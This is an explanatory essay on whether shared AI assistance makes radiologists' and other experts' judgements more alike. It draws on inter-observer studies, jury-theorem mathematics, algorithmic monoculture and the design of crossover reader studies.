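# Does AI assistance make independent expert judgements more alike? Evidence from inter-observer studies

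## Independent expert judgement and what AI assistance may do to it

Many breast cancer screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. Each decides separately whether the woman should come back for more tests, and any disagreement is settled by discussion or by a third reader. Hospitals have begun to add AI software that marks suspicious spots and scores how suspicious they are. If both radiologists see the same marks, they may agree more often, and it is not obvious whether that is an improvement. The same question arises wherever several experts judge one case and can consult the same AI, for instance when scientists review a paper. Inter-observer studies, in which several experts judge the same set of cases, are one way to investigate it.

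Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used mammograms of 758 women from the Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. Half of the women had been diagnosed with cancer within two years of the image. Two radiologists each did the first reading for half of the images, and a third did the second reading without knowing the first verdict. Any image that either reader flagged went to a joint discussion. Six weeks later, the same radiologists reread the images with a commercial AI system's output on screen, which included a marker at each suspicious location and a score from 0 to 100.

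With the AI, the readers caught 284 of the 379 cancers, down from 307 without it, and recalled 53 healthy women, down from 124. They missed 39 cancers that they had caught unaided and caught 16 that they had missed. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues do not report how often the two readers agreed with each other in either session, but they do report that the readers withdrew a flag 168 times, and that in 57 of those cases the woman had cancer. Some of these reversals might have happened without the AI, because a radiologist does not always reach the same verdict on a second reading.

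Inter-observer agreement is how far different experts give the same answer on the same cases. Intra-observer agreement is how far one expert gives the same answer on the same case at two times; strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the example of a radiologist who reads one mammogram differently on different days. Researchers can measure both without knowing who is right. To judge who is right, they need a reference standard, the answer they treat as true. In the Swedish study it came from a regional cancer registry, which relies on pathology to verify each diagnosis. Where no such record exists, researchers often use a consensus of experts, which is less reliable because those experts can share mistakes.

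AI assistance means that the expert sees the AI's output on a case and still makes the decision. The output may be on screen during the reading, as it was in Sweden, or appear only after the expert has recorded a first judgement. Hospitals can also use AI to replace one of the two radiologists or to sort images into high-risk and low-risk groups, but these uses are not AI assistance in this sense.

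Over-reliance, also called automation bias, is accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong. People can over-rely on AI and still get good results on average. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) distinguishes how readily people accept advice from how well they tell right advice from wrong. In its mathematical model, someone who is poor at telling them apart can still do well by accepting nearly all advice, because the AI is more accurate than the person and its corrections help more than its occasional errors hurt.

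### What a second reader is for

Double reading is expensive, and countries differ on whether to pay for it. The NHS guidance *Breast screening* makes it mandatory in the NHS programme and advises pairing inexperienced readers with experienced ones, while single reading is the norm in the United States. Double reading is used because the second reader catches some of what the first one misses. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screening mammograms, each judged by two readers who did not know each other's verdict. Single reading found 616 cancers. The second reader found 82 more, but this also meant recalling 612 more women, most of whom did not have cancer.

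Pooling doctors' separate judgements also helps outside screening. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, pooled diagnoses that physicians had made separately on written cases. Groups as small as two did better than individual physicians, and groups of nonspecialists did better than individual specialists. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined radiologists' separate mammogram readings by simple rules such as majority vote. The combined readings outperformed the best single radiologist.

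All of this depends on the experts not making the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, states that people's errors cancel only when they err in different directions, and accumulate when they err in the same direction.

Two experts' judgements are independent if a mistake by one is no guide to whether the other made the same mistake. Independence does not require frequent disagreement. Two radiologists can agree on 97 images in 100 and still meet this definition.

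Real readers' judgements fall well short of independence even without AI. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed the records of 401,682 women who attended screening in England between 2012 and 2014. Two readers judged each woman's mammograms, and both reported not knowing the other's decision. Of these women, 6,856 were diagnosed with cancer at that screen, at the next one, or in between. The first reader did not recall 49% of them for further tests, and the second did not recall 46%. If those decisions had been unrelated, both readers would have failed to recall the same woman in about 23% of cases. The actual figure, calculated from the paper's counts, was 43%.

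Much of that gap probably has little to do with how radiologists think. More than a third of the cancers were found only at the next screening, usually about three years later, and many of those may have left nothing visible on the earlier image. But exactly one of the two readers flagged 680 of the cancers, about a tenth, and a second reading can help the women who had them. Because hard cases are hard for every reader, experts' errors were never fully independent, and a study of AI assistance has to find out whether the assistance makes them less so.

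Breast screening programmes do not always keep the two readings independent. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, reporting systems in the United Kingdom let the second reader look up the first reader's opinion, although readers who cannot see it recall more women and detect more cancers. European guidance used to recommend hiding the first opinion from the second reader, but *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* notes that the newer version recommends this only for research studies. A colleague's opinion could therefore influence a second reading before AI was introduced. AI differs in that both readers can be exposed to it on every image.

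### Three reasons why agreement may rise

*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of novices learning to diagnose lung cancer, points out that AI can change both how accurately people judge and how independent their errors are. A rise in agreement could come from either change.

In a hypothetical example, two radiologists disagree on 10 of 100 mammograms when they work alone, and on 4 when both can see the AI's marks. Why do they disagree on six fewer?

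The radiologists may have agreed more because they were right more often. Two people who are always right never disagree, so help that makes each of them more accurate will usually make them more alike too. For example, the AI might mark a faint cluster of calcium specks that one radiologist had overlooked, and when she looks again, she flags the cancer as her colleague did. If all six disagreements ended this way, the added agreement did no harm.

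Random scatter between radiologists may also have fallen. Radiologists differ in how suspicious an image must look before they flag it, and the same radiologist may be stricter on one day than on another. A score from 0 to 100 gives them a common reference, which can reduce disagreements over borderline images even though neither radiologist has noticed anything new. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues describe a similar effect. They think the AI nudges a radiologist's operating point, the balance between missed cancers and false alarms, towards its own. They see a possible benefit in this, because readers would vary less and women would receive a more equal service.

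But a common standard also has to be set at the right level. In the Swedish study, the AI's threshold matched the habits of radiologists in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. The study radiologists were reading a set in which half of the women had cancer, and without the AI they had apparently become more suspicious than radiologists are in ordinary screening. If the AI made them less suspicious, it spared 71 healthy women a recall but left a net 23 more cancers undetected. Whether that is a good trade depends on how one weighs unnecessary recalls against missed cancers, and closer agreement between the readers would not help to decide it.

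The worrying explanation is that the radiologists converged on the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. We can distinguish this from convergence on the truth only in AI-wrong cases, where the AI's advice contradicts the reference standard. In these cases, two radiologists who rely on the AI will both make its mistake, when perhaps only one or neither would have erred unaided. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues treat such over-reliance as a different type of automation bias from the nudge, and one to avoid.

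A count of agreements can miss this. Suppose two radiologists working alone both flag a cancer, but both drop the flag when the AI leaves it unmarked. They agreed before and they agree afterwards, so the agreement figure stays the same, even though the woman has lost both of her chances of detection. Intra-observer agreement is not much help either, because software that gives the same output for the same image each time will make a radiologist who relies on it more consistent with himself, whether or not his readings are correct.

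The three explanations can all be true of one study, on different images. Homogenisation means that assistance reduces the differences between experts' judgements of the same case by more than higher accuracy alone would. Researchers therefore have to subtract any convergence on the truth before claiming to have found homogenisation.

Most studies report the rise in agreement as a benefit without estimating how much of it comes from readers converging on the truth. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, five clinicians looked for hip fractures in children, with and without AI. With AI, their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.61, and the paper takes this as a sign of "enhanced consistency across readers". The junior clinicians also became more accurate, so it is a fair guess that part of the rise was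 convergence on the truth, but the kappa values alone cannot show how much. *AI-assisted Decision-support Framework for Breast Density and Background Parenchymal Enhancement Assessment* describes its own higher agreement as retrospective support for consistency, not proof of a benefit in practice, but still counts consistency in the AI's favour.

### Should experts differ at all?

Whether a rise in agreement seems good depends partly on an older dispute about what variation between experts is. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) regard much of it as a defect. Their subject is variability in judgements that should be identical, as when two doctors in the same city give different diagnoses to identical patients. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony argues that a diagnosis has a correct answer, so two doctors who differ over the same patient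 cannot both be right. He also describes an investment firm that gave all its analysts the same figures on one company. Any two of their valuations differed by 44% on average, and the firm's leaders had no idea that the spread was so wide.

In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman explains the case against noise to Nesterak. Overall error consists of bias, which is the average error, and noise, which is the scatter around that average, so reducing either one reduces the total. An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answer by giving many people the same case and looking at the spread of their judgements. Kahneman and Sibony recommend algorithms as one remedy, because an algorithm isn't affected by mood and returns the same judgement every time. Someone who accepts this argument will welcome an AI that makes radiologists' judgements more alike.

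Reducing noise is sure to reduce error only if bias stays the same. If the AI pulls every radiologist towards the same wrong answer on the same images, noise falls while bias grows, and a check that measures only the spread of their answers will show the fall in noise but not the growth in bias. Sibony concedes that algorithms can introduce systematic bias and calls this a very serious issue, but he thinks the answer is to make sure they are unbiased rather than to reject them.

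People who defend variation consider the pair or committee rather than the single expert. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, call disagreement among diverse experts an important feature of peer review. Several reviewers are useful because they notice different things, so a second review that nearly duplicates the first adds little. Baumann and colleagues also cite an experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which a paper's outcome depended a good deal on which reviewers it got. Kahneman would reasonably call that noise, and it can be unfair to an author, but the same disagreements can also give an editor useful information.

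Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, defends independence on philosophical grounds. He distinguishes two meanings of the term. Experts may decide autonomously, without accepting a claim merely because another expert does, or they may bring different perspectives, with different skills and knowledge. He values both because a group with more critical viewpoints is less likely to settle on an error.

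Wright also criticises a proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that a claim is more likely to be true when the experts who agree on it are more autonomous. The proof assumes that autonomous and dependent groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. But dependent experts agree more often in general, so this assumption means that all of their extra agreement is on false claims. If one assumes instead that both groups agree equally often on false claims, the extra agreement is all on true claims, and agreement among dependent experts is the better evidence. Dependence alone therefore doesn't determine how reliable agreement is. When two radiologists share an AI, the reliability of their agreement depends on whether they agree more often on correct or incorrect readings, and that depends on how often the AI is wrong and what they do when it is.

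The two camps agree more about practice than their slogans suggest. Kahneman grants that variety is valuable among film reviewers, in creative work, and in teams whose members judge different parts of a problem. One of the main ways he and Sibony recommend reducing noise is to collect several judgements independently and then combine them, which is roughly what double reading is meant to do. Sibony warns about meetings in which the boss gives her forecast first and everyone else drifts towards it, so that the company never learns how far its people differed. An AI score shown before either radiologist has formed a view could have much the same effect.

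## Why shared advice can make experts better and panels worse

The advice to collect several judgements independently and then combine them has a mathematical basis much older than AI. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem, which concerns majority votes. Suppose the members of a group choose between two answers, one of them correct. Each member is right with the same probability p, and their mistakes are independent. For a group of three, the majority is right with probability

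p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second covers the three ways exactly two can be right. If p is 0.8, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With thirteen such people, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time, as Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) note in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*. When p is below one half, each extra pair of members makes the majority less reliable.

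The theorem also applies when two radiologists send their disagreements to a third reader. If the third reader judges separately, the final decision is the one that two of the three support.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that votes can be correlated even when no voter influences another, because voters share evidence, methods and working conditions. If one voter is wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to be misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. Hiding the first radiologist's opinion from the second prevents one from influencing the other, but their errors can still be correlated if both see the same AI score.

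In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) show how shared evidence limits a jury's accuracy. Their jurors interpret the evidence separately and usually well, but the evidence itself can mislead, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene. Adding jurors brings the majority closer to the best possible interpretation of the evidence but can't correct misleading evidence, so the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

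Even without AI, radiologists who read the same image share its limitations. If a cancer has left no visible trace, adding more readers will not reveal it. An AI that analyses only that image adds no new evidence about the patient either. It may help the readers interpret the image, but it also gives them a common source of misinterpretation.

A panel can tolerate some dependence between its members' votes. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1991) extended the theorem to correlated votes. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) summarises the result. Condorcet's conclusions still hold if the average correlation between pairs of votes stays below a limit, which is lower for larger juries. Kaniovski adds that pairwise correlations alone do not determine the majority's accuracy. Positive correlation makes a competent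 jury worse in one of his two theorems and has no effect in the other, because the theorems make different assumptions about how groups of more than two jurors err together.

### Averages and the value of another expert

When experts give numbers, such as the size of a tumour, the usual way to combine them is to take the average. Suppose that n experts' errors all have the same variance σ², a measure of scatter, and that every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that move in perfect step. The variance of their average is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For k independent experts it would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent experts:

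k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three experts whose errors correlate at 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent experts, and at 0.5 they are equivalent to 1.5. As the number of experts (n) grows, the equivalent number of independent experts (k) approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 a thousand experts are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied a more general form of this problem and found that the upper bounds on precision tend to be "remarkably low".

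Shared AI advice could both raise the correlation between experts' errors (ρ) and lower each expert's error variance (σ²). If ρ rose from 0.2 to 0.5, σ² would have to fall by 30% to keep the average of three experts as precise as before. The formula applies to averages, not majority votes. It measures only scatter, so it does not include any constant bias shared by all the experts.

Another result about averages applies to a single case. For any set of estimates,

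group's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

where the group's estimate is the average of its members' estimates, and diversity is the average squared distance of those estimates from the group's. Krogh and Vedelsby derived this in the 1990s for groups of neural networks, and Scott Page later made it well known as a result about groups of people. It is an identity, so it needs no assumption about independence.

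For example, suppose a tumour measures 20 mm and three radiologists estimate 16, 21 and 26 mm. Their average is 21 mm, so the group's squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 16, 1 and 36, which average 17.7, and the diversity is 16.7. Then they see an AI's estimate of 24 mm, and each moves halfway towards it, to 20, 22.5 and 25 mm. The average individual squared error falls to 10.4. But diversity falls by more, to 4.2, so the group's squared error rises from 1 to 6.25.

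Diversity isn't good in itself. A fourth radiologist who guessed wildly would add diversity, but she would also add individual error and could easily make the group's estimate worse. Assistance helps the group only if it reduces individual error more than it reduces diversity.

### Three readers who share one AI

Yes-or-no verdicts need a different calculation. Take three readers who are each right on 80% of cases, with independent mistakes. An AI is right on 85% of cases, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. On every case, each reader adopts the AI's answer with probability 0.5 and otherwise judges alone. A reader's accuracy is now

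0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.825

so each of them has gained 2.5 percentage points.

To find the panel's accuracy, we have to treat the AI's right and wrong answers separately:

- When the AI is right, a reader is right either by adopting its answer or by judging alone and getting it right. The probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and the majority is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.
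- When the AI is wrong, a reader is right only by judging alone and getting it right. The probability is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the majority is right with probability 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352.

The AI is right on 85% of cases, so the panel's overall accuracy is

0.85 × 0.972 + 0.15 × 0.352 = 0.879

Without the AI it was 89.6%. The panel has got worse even though each reader has improved. Researchers have also measured this kind of loss in simulated committees.

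The panel gains only if the AI's accuracy, a, is above about 87.7%, the break-even point at which 0.972a + 0.352(1 − a) = 0.896. Individual readers gain from any AI that is right more than 80% of the time, so an AI whose accuracy is between 80% and about 87.7% makes each reader more accurate but the panel less accurate.

The panel does worse because its readers share one AI. If each reader used a different AI, and each AI was right on 85% of cases and made unrelated mistakes, individual accuracy would again be 82.5%, but the majority would be right 91.9% of the time. The correlation between pairs of readers does not fully describe the effect of sharing. Kaniovski's formula, which assumes that jurors' votes have only pairwise correlations, gives a majority accuracy of 85.7% for readers who share an AI, about two points too low.

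Larger panels lose more accuracy when their readers share an AI. The majority vote of five readers is correct 94.2% of the time without the AI and 89.0% with it. In a very large panel, accuracy approaches 100% without the AI but only 85% with it, which is the AI's own accuracy. This is because only about 40% of the readers are right when the AI is wrong, so the majority is wrong too.

Theorists studied this structure long before anyone applied it to AI. In one of the two models of dependent voting that Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989) introduced in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, each voter copies an opinion leader with a fixed probability and otherwise votes alone. Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, credit Goodin and Spiekermann with letting the leader's accuracy differ from the voters', as the AI's does here. Karge and colleagues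 also calculate that if voters are right 80% of the time on their own, the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right even when the leader is wrong, as long as each voter copies the leader less than 37.5% of the time. This limit is lower for less accurate voters. In an example from Grofman and colleagues, voters who are right 60% of the time on their own copy the leader 20% of the time, which is enough to make a large group no more accurate than its leader.

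For three readers, the outcome also depends heavily on how often they adopt the AI's answer:

| Chance that a reader adopts the AI's answer | Individual accuracy | Majority accuracy | AI accuracy at which the panel breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 89.6% | – |
| 10% | 80.5% | 89.9% | 82.5% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 89.3% | 85.8% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 87.9% | 87.7% |
| 70% | 83.5% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
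| 100% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 89.6% |

Light reliance on the AI helps the panel slightly, because the readers seldom copy the same mistake. But if all three readers always adopt the AI's answer, the panel gives the same result as the AI alone.

These figures all assume that the readers' unaided mistakes are independent, which was not true of the readers Quinn and colleagues studied. Suppose 80% of cases are easy and 20% are hard, and each reader is right on 90% of the easy cases but only 40% of the hard ones. Each reader is still right on 80% of cases overall, but the unaided majority is now right on only 84.8%, because the readers tend to be wrong on the same hard cases.

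This panel has less accuracy to lose from shared advice. If the AI is right on 85% of easy and hard cases alike, and readers adopt its answer half the time, the majority's accuracy rises by about 1.5 percentage points. If the AI is also less accurate on the hard cases, with 45% right compared with 95% of the easy ones, the gain shrinks to about half a point. So the fall from 89.6% to 87.9% shows that shared advice can harm a panel, but it doesn't predict the result for mammography, which would depend on how far the readers' errors already overlap with each other and with the AI's.

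The model also assumes that readers adopt wrong advice as readily as right advice. If they could tell the two apart modestly well, adopting right advice 50% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time, the panel would be as accurate as it was without advice.

The same AI could help the panel if it voted separately and the readers never saw its answer. Grofman and colleagues report that the best rule for combining independent votes weights each voter in proportion to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. For three unaided readers and this AI, this means accepting the AI's answer unless all three readers disagree with it. The combined verdict would be right 92% of the time, against 87.9% when the readers see the AI's answer first. This suggests that the timing of the advice can matter as much as its quality, although the calculation again assumes independent mistakes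 and a separate AI vote isn't AI assistance in the sense used here.

### One expert, a panel, or a second opinion elsewhere

When one expert decides a case alone, there is no panel to harm, and the argument against noise is at its strongest. The diversity identity can even be turned round to support it:

average individual squared error = group's squared error + diversity

This is Kahneman's division of error into bias and noise. If the group is large enough to represent all the radiologists a patient might have been given, its error is the bias on her case, and the identity's diversity term is the noise. A patient whom the hospital assigns to one radiologist at random gets no benefit from the others' opinions, but she bears the risk of an unlucky assignment. If assistance makes the radiologists' judgements less scattered and leaves their bias unchanged, her expected squared error falls by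 exactly the amount of noise removed.

An average over many cases can hide a change in the bias on a single case. An AI might overestimate half of all tumours and underestimate the other half, so that its average error is zero, and still pull every radiologist in the same wrong direction on any given tumour. A patient with one radiologist may still be better off, because the AI's advice also reduces the scatter between radiologists. In the tumour example, the average individual squared error fell although the group's estimate moved away from the truth. A panel that averages its members' estimates does not get the same benefit, because averaging had already removed much of the scatter and cannot remove an error that all the members share.

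The value of variety may also depend on the stage of the work. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two AI systems repeatedly analyse data on immigration and social policy that 73 human teams had already studied. They argue that variety is useful in choosing methods, but that turning the results into a verdict requires discipline. When they told one system to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, its share of supportive verdicts rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates barely changed. No human experts took advice in this experiment, so it is only an analogy. Still, it seems plausible that two radiologists who notice different things in an image help each other more than two who notice the same spot and apply different thresholds to it.

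Independence can matter even without a panel. A patient who doubts one hospital's diagnosis may go to another, and a rejected job applicant may apply to another firm. The second judgement is valuable only if it might correct the first. With the three-reader model's numbers, two readers would both be wrong in 4% of cases without AI, 6.25% if they shared an AI, and 3.1% if they used different AIs whose mistakes were unrelated.

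Economists and computer scientists use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses firms that hire in turn from one pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than any one evaluator. The paper shows that every firm may do best for itself by choosing the algorithm, yet the firms together may hire worse people than if all had kept their own evaluators. If two firms share a ranking, the second to choose simply takes the next name on the list, whereas its own evaluator would have judged the remaining applicants independently.

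It is unclear how serious the loss is in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on the loss of total welfare in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". It leaves the question open for other models. A bound on the total doesn't show how the loss is distributed, which is the concern of *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). The average quality of hires might hardly change even if every firm turns down the same applicant because the shared algorithm rates her too low. Similarly, two hospitals that use the same AI could both miss a patient's cancer because the AI missed it.

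## How a crossover reader study is run, and what it needs to detect homogenisation

Researchers have to measure how often two hospitals that share an AI will miss the same cancers, because calculation alone can't show it. The usual method is a crossover reader study, in which the same experts judge the same cases with and without AI, in a balanced order. The Swedish mammography study was not a crossover in this sense, because all of its radiologists read the images without AI first.

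### A prostate cancer study, step by step

In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) ran a large crossover study with 61 readers from 17 countries. 43 were in clinical practice and 18 were in training.

The researchers drew 360 MRI scans at random from a collection assembled by four European centres. The reference standard for most men was tissue from a biopsy or a surgically removed prostate. For the 61 men who had no biopsy, it was at least three years of follow-up. By this standard, 122 of the 360 men had significant cancer. The study readers did not help to set the standard, which matters because experts who do will tend to agree with it. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), non-binding guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, recommends the same separation.

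The researchers then divided scans and readers at random into six sets, each with 60 scans and 8 to 11 readers. They balanced the sets for hospital, share of cancers and readers' experience.

In the first session, each reader judged half of her 60 scans unaided and half with the AI on screen, in four alternating blocks. The AI supplied a map of suspicious areas and a score from 1 to 10. After a four-week washout, meant to let the readers forget what they had seen, each reader judged all the scans again in a new order, using the AI only for those she had first read without it. This gave 3,660 pairs of readings, each made up of one aided and one unaided reading of the same scan by the same person.

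On average, readers using the AI flagged 96.8% of the men with significant cancer, up from 94.3% without it, and correctly cleared 50.1% of the other men, up from 46.7%. The study's main measures all concerned accuracy, so they do not show whether the readers had more of their remaining mistakes in common.

### What the pairing removes

Radiologists differ in skill and cases differ in difficulty, and either difference could pass for an effect of the AI. A simple model shows how a crossover removes both. Suppose that a reader's score on a case is the sum of

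reader's level + case's level + a (if the AI is on screen) + s (if it is the second session) + random scatter

Subtracting a reader's unaided score for a case from her aided score for the same case removes both the reader's level and the case's level. Apart from scatter, the difference is a + s for the cases she read unaided first and a − s for the cases she read with the AI first, where a is the effect of the AI and s is the change from the first reading to the second. The average of the two is a.

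Reading order is worth balancing because the effect of AI can differ between sessions. In *Improving Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy of Mammography* (2020), 14 radiologists read 240 mammograms in a crossover. On the images that the AI scored as least suspicious, they took about as long with the AI as without it in the first session, but slightly less time with it in the second. A study that always put the AI second would have reported only the time saving.

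Researchers could instead give the AI to one group of experts and compare them with a separate group who work alone. Nobody would then read a case twice or carry anything over from the AI into unaided work. But any difference in skill between the groups would affect the results. If readers' accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, two random groups of ten will typically differ by 2 or 3 points, and occasionally by 5, before the AI has any effect. The gains in the prostate study were only about 3 points. Comparisons of agreement have the same problem, since a group whose members happened to train together may agree more often for that reason alone.

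Even in a paired study, the results hold for other readers and cases only if the analysis allows for variation among both, as Gallas (2022) explains in *Reader Study Designs and Analysis*, a tutorial on such studies. The 3,660 pairs in the prostate study are not independent observations, because one confusing scan can mislead several readers, and a reader who distrusts the AI may do so on all 60 of her scans. Twilt and colleagues used the Obuchowski–Rockette method, a form of analysis of variance that allows for these correlations.

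This limits what a small group of readers can show. Suppose the benefit of the AI varies between readers with a standard deviation of 4 points. With six readers, that variation alone gives the average benefit a margin of error of about 3 points either way, however many cases they read. When the study measures agreement, six readers form 15 pairs, but each reader belongs to five of them, so one unusual reader affects a third of the pairs.

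### Showing the AI after a first judgement

In a sequential design, the expert judges a case alone, then sees the AI's output and may immediately revise her answer. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) found this kind of design in 22 of 110 radiology experiments. Memory is not a problem, because the expert is meant to remember her first judgement. Because little time passes between the two judgements, her day-to-day inconsistency adds less scatter than in a crossover.

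The FDA guidance names two drawbacks. The reader spends extra time on each case, so part of any improvement may come from the second look. She may also be less ready to flag a suspicious spot unaided when she knows she will see the AI's output next, which exaggerates the AI's benefit. The FDA suggests ending some randomly chosen cases after the unaided reading and telling the reader only after she has answered. Researchers could also have readers look at some cases a second time without the AI, to measure how much the extra time alone helps.

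A sequential study could also find little homogenisation from an AI that would cause much more if its output were on screen from the start, because writing down a first judgement may itself protect independence. A radiologist who has recorded an opinion may stick to it, whereas one who sees the AI's mark at the outset may never form her own. The FDA advises matching the design to the intended use, with a sequential study for software that radiologists consult after their own reading and a crossover for software that is available throughout.

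### How well published studies are designed

Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 studies in which radiologists diagnosed cancer with and without AI. The reviewers rated half of the studies as raising some concern (13) or high concern (4) about bias, most often because of the order of the readings. Many studies did not randomise, and the reading with AI often came second, when radiologists might remember the case.

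Four of the studies had no washout and let readers revise their answers after seeing the AI, and four did not report how they dealt with rereading. Most of the others left a gap of one week to six months between readings. When Zhao and colleagues dropped seven studies that lacked a washout or did not report the order, pooled sensitivity (the share of cancers found) still rose from 61% without AI to 74% with it. The gain in the full set was similar, from about 66% to 79%, so missing washouts are unlikely to explain most of it. But the studies varied widely, and Zhao and colleagues describe the overall improvement in accuracy as not statistically significant.

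Part of the problem is that only two of the 34 studies reported a confidence interval for the difference between aided and unaided readings. The reviewers therefore had to pool the two conditions as if they came from separate groups, and lost the precision that pairing is meant to provide.

The studies were also small, with a median of 5.5 readers and about 160 images. An older review of 51 studies, *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, found a median of six readers, so the number of readers has hardly changed. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* (Nuutinen and Leskelä, 2023) covered 29 experiments with AI decision support and found none in which the researchers explained how they had chosen the number of experts.

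All of this concerns accuracy, which Zhao and colleagues pooled. The typical study is even less able to detect homogenisation. With 160 images and an AI that is right on 85% of them, the AI would be wrong on about 24.

### Memory, learning and the laboratory

Radiologists seem to forget most images fairly quickly. Haygood and colleagues cite experiments in which readers recognised images only slightly better than chance after gaps of minutes to days, and one in which readers had no conscious memory of the images after 50 days. But people who still remember non-medical images after a month may remember them for a year. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions. Among the 68 experiments in which memory could have mattered, Haygood and colleagues found a median gap of 14 days, and more than half of the reports omitted at least one relevant detail.

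A balanced order stops memory from favouring one condition, but memory still affects the results. A reader who remembers a case will tend to repeat her first answer, whether she first read it with the AI or without. This makes her aided and unaided readings more alike, which hides part of any effect the AI had. If a study with a short washout finds no rise in shared mistakes, the reason may be that readers still remembered some cases.

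Learning from the AI is harder to deal with, because a radiologist can forget every image and still keep a habit. After a session with the AI, she may look more carefully in the places it tends to mark, or she may adopt its threshold. If this moves her later unaided scores by k in the same direction as the AI does, the cases she read with the AI first give a − s − k, the average becomes a − k/2, and the study underestimates the AI's effect. If the habit makes readers more alike, their unaided agreement also rises, and the difference between the conditions shrinks. Researchers have measured carry-over from AI use in other experiments.

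Alternating blocks make it worse, since many unaided readings in the first session come after a block with the AI. The remedy is to collect some unaided readings before anyone has used the AI, and to keep one group that never uses it. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates a community of researchers who can all ask one AI for the best performer's current approach, and records in every round how much their approaches differ. A reader study could similarly insert short unaided sets at intervals to see whether the experts' answers become more alike.

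Enriching the case mix with cancers saves effort, but the FDA warns that readers who sense an unusual number of cancers may change how they read. On average, about half of the patients in the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed had cancer. One of these studies used 52 oesophageal cancers that every radiologist at the hospital had originally missed.

Enrichment also changes the mix of AI errors that readers can share. Suppose an AI misses 20% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. In 10,000 cases, it would make 1,000 misses and 250 false alarms if half were cancers, but 20 misses and 495 false alarms if 1% were. A study of the first set would mostly measure whether readers share the AI's misses, while in practice most of the errors they could share would be false alarms. Researchers should therefore report the two kinds of error separately.

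Finally, people may behave differently when no patient depends on the answer. They might rely on the AI to finish sooner, or resist it because they suspect a test, and it's hard to say which is more likely. Laboratory studies also often leave out information. In 22 of the experiments that Nuutinen and Leskelä reviewed, the screen showed the AI's output but no background information on the patient. Colleagues in a hospital may know different things about a patient, which can make them less likely to make the same mistakes. An experiment that removes those differences from both conditions may misjudge how independent their judgements are without AI, and so how much AI could reduce that independence.

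### Enough cases on which the AI is wrong

Only cases the AI gets wrong can show whether experts are following the AI or the truth. If the AI is right on 85% of cases, a set of 200 will contain about 30 that it gets wrong, though by chance there could be 20 or 40.

Thirty cases on which the AI is wrong leave a lot of uncertainty. If two readers err together on 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their rate of shared error runs from about 32% to 68%. To detect homogenisation, researchers need to compare this rate with and without the AI. Suppose the readers erred together on 6 of the 30 cases without the AI and on 12 with it, because nine cases became shared errors and three stopped being shared errors. The 95% interval for this rise of 20 percentage points runs from about −1 to 41, so even a doubling of shared errors would be compatible with no effect. With 120 such cases and the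 same proportions, the interval would run from about 9 to 31. Adding readers would help only to a limited extent, because they would all judge the same 30 cases.

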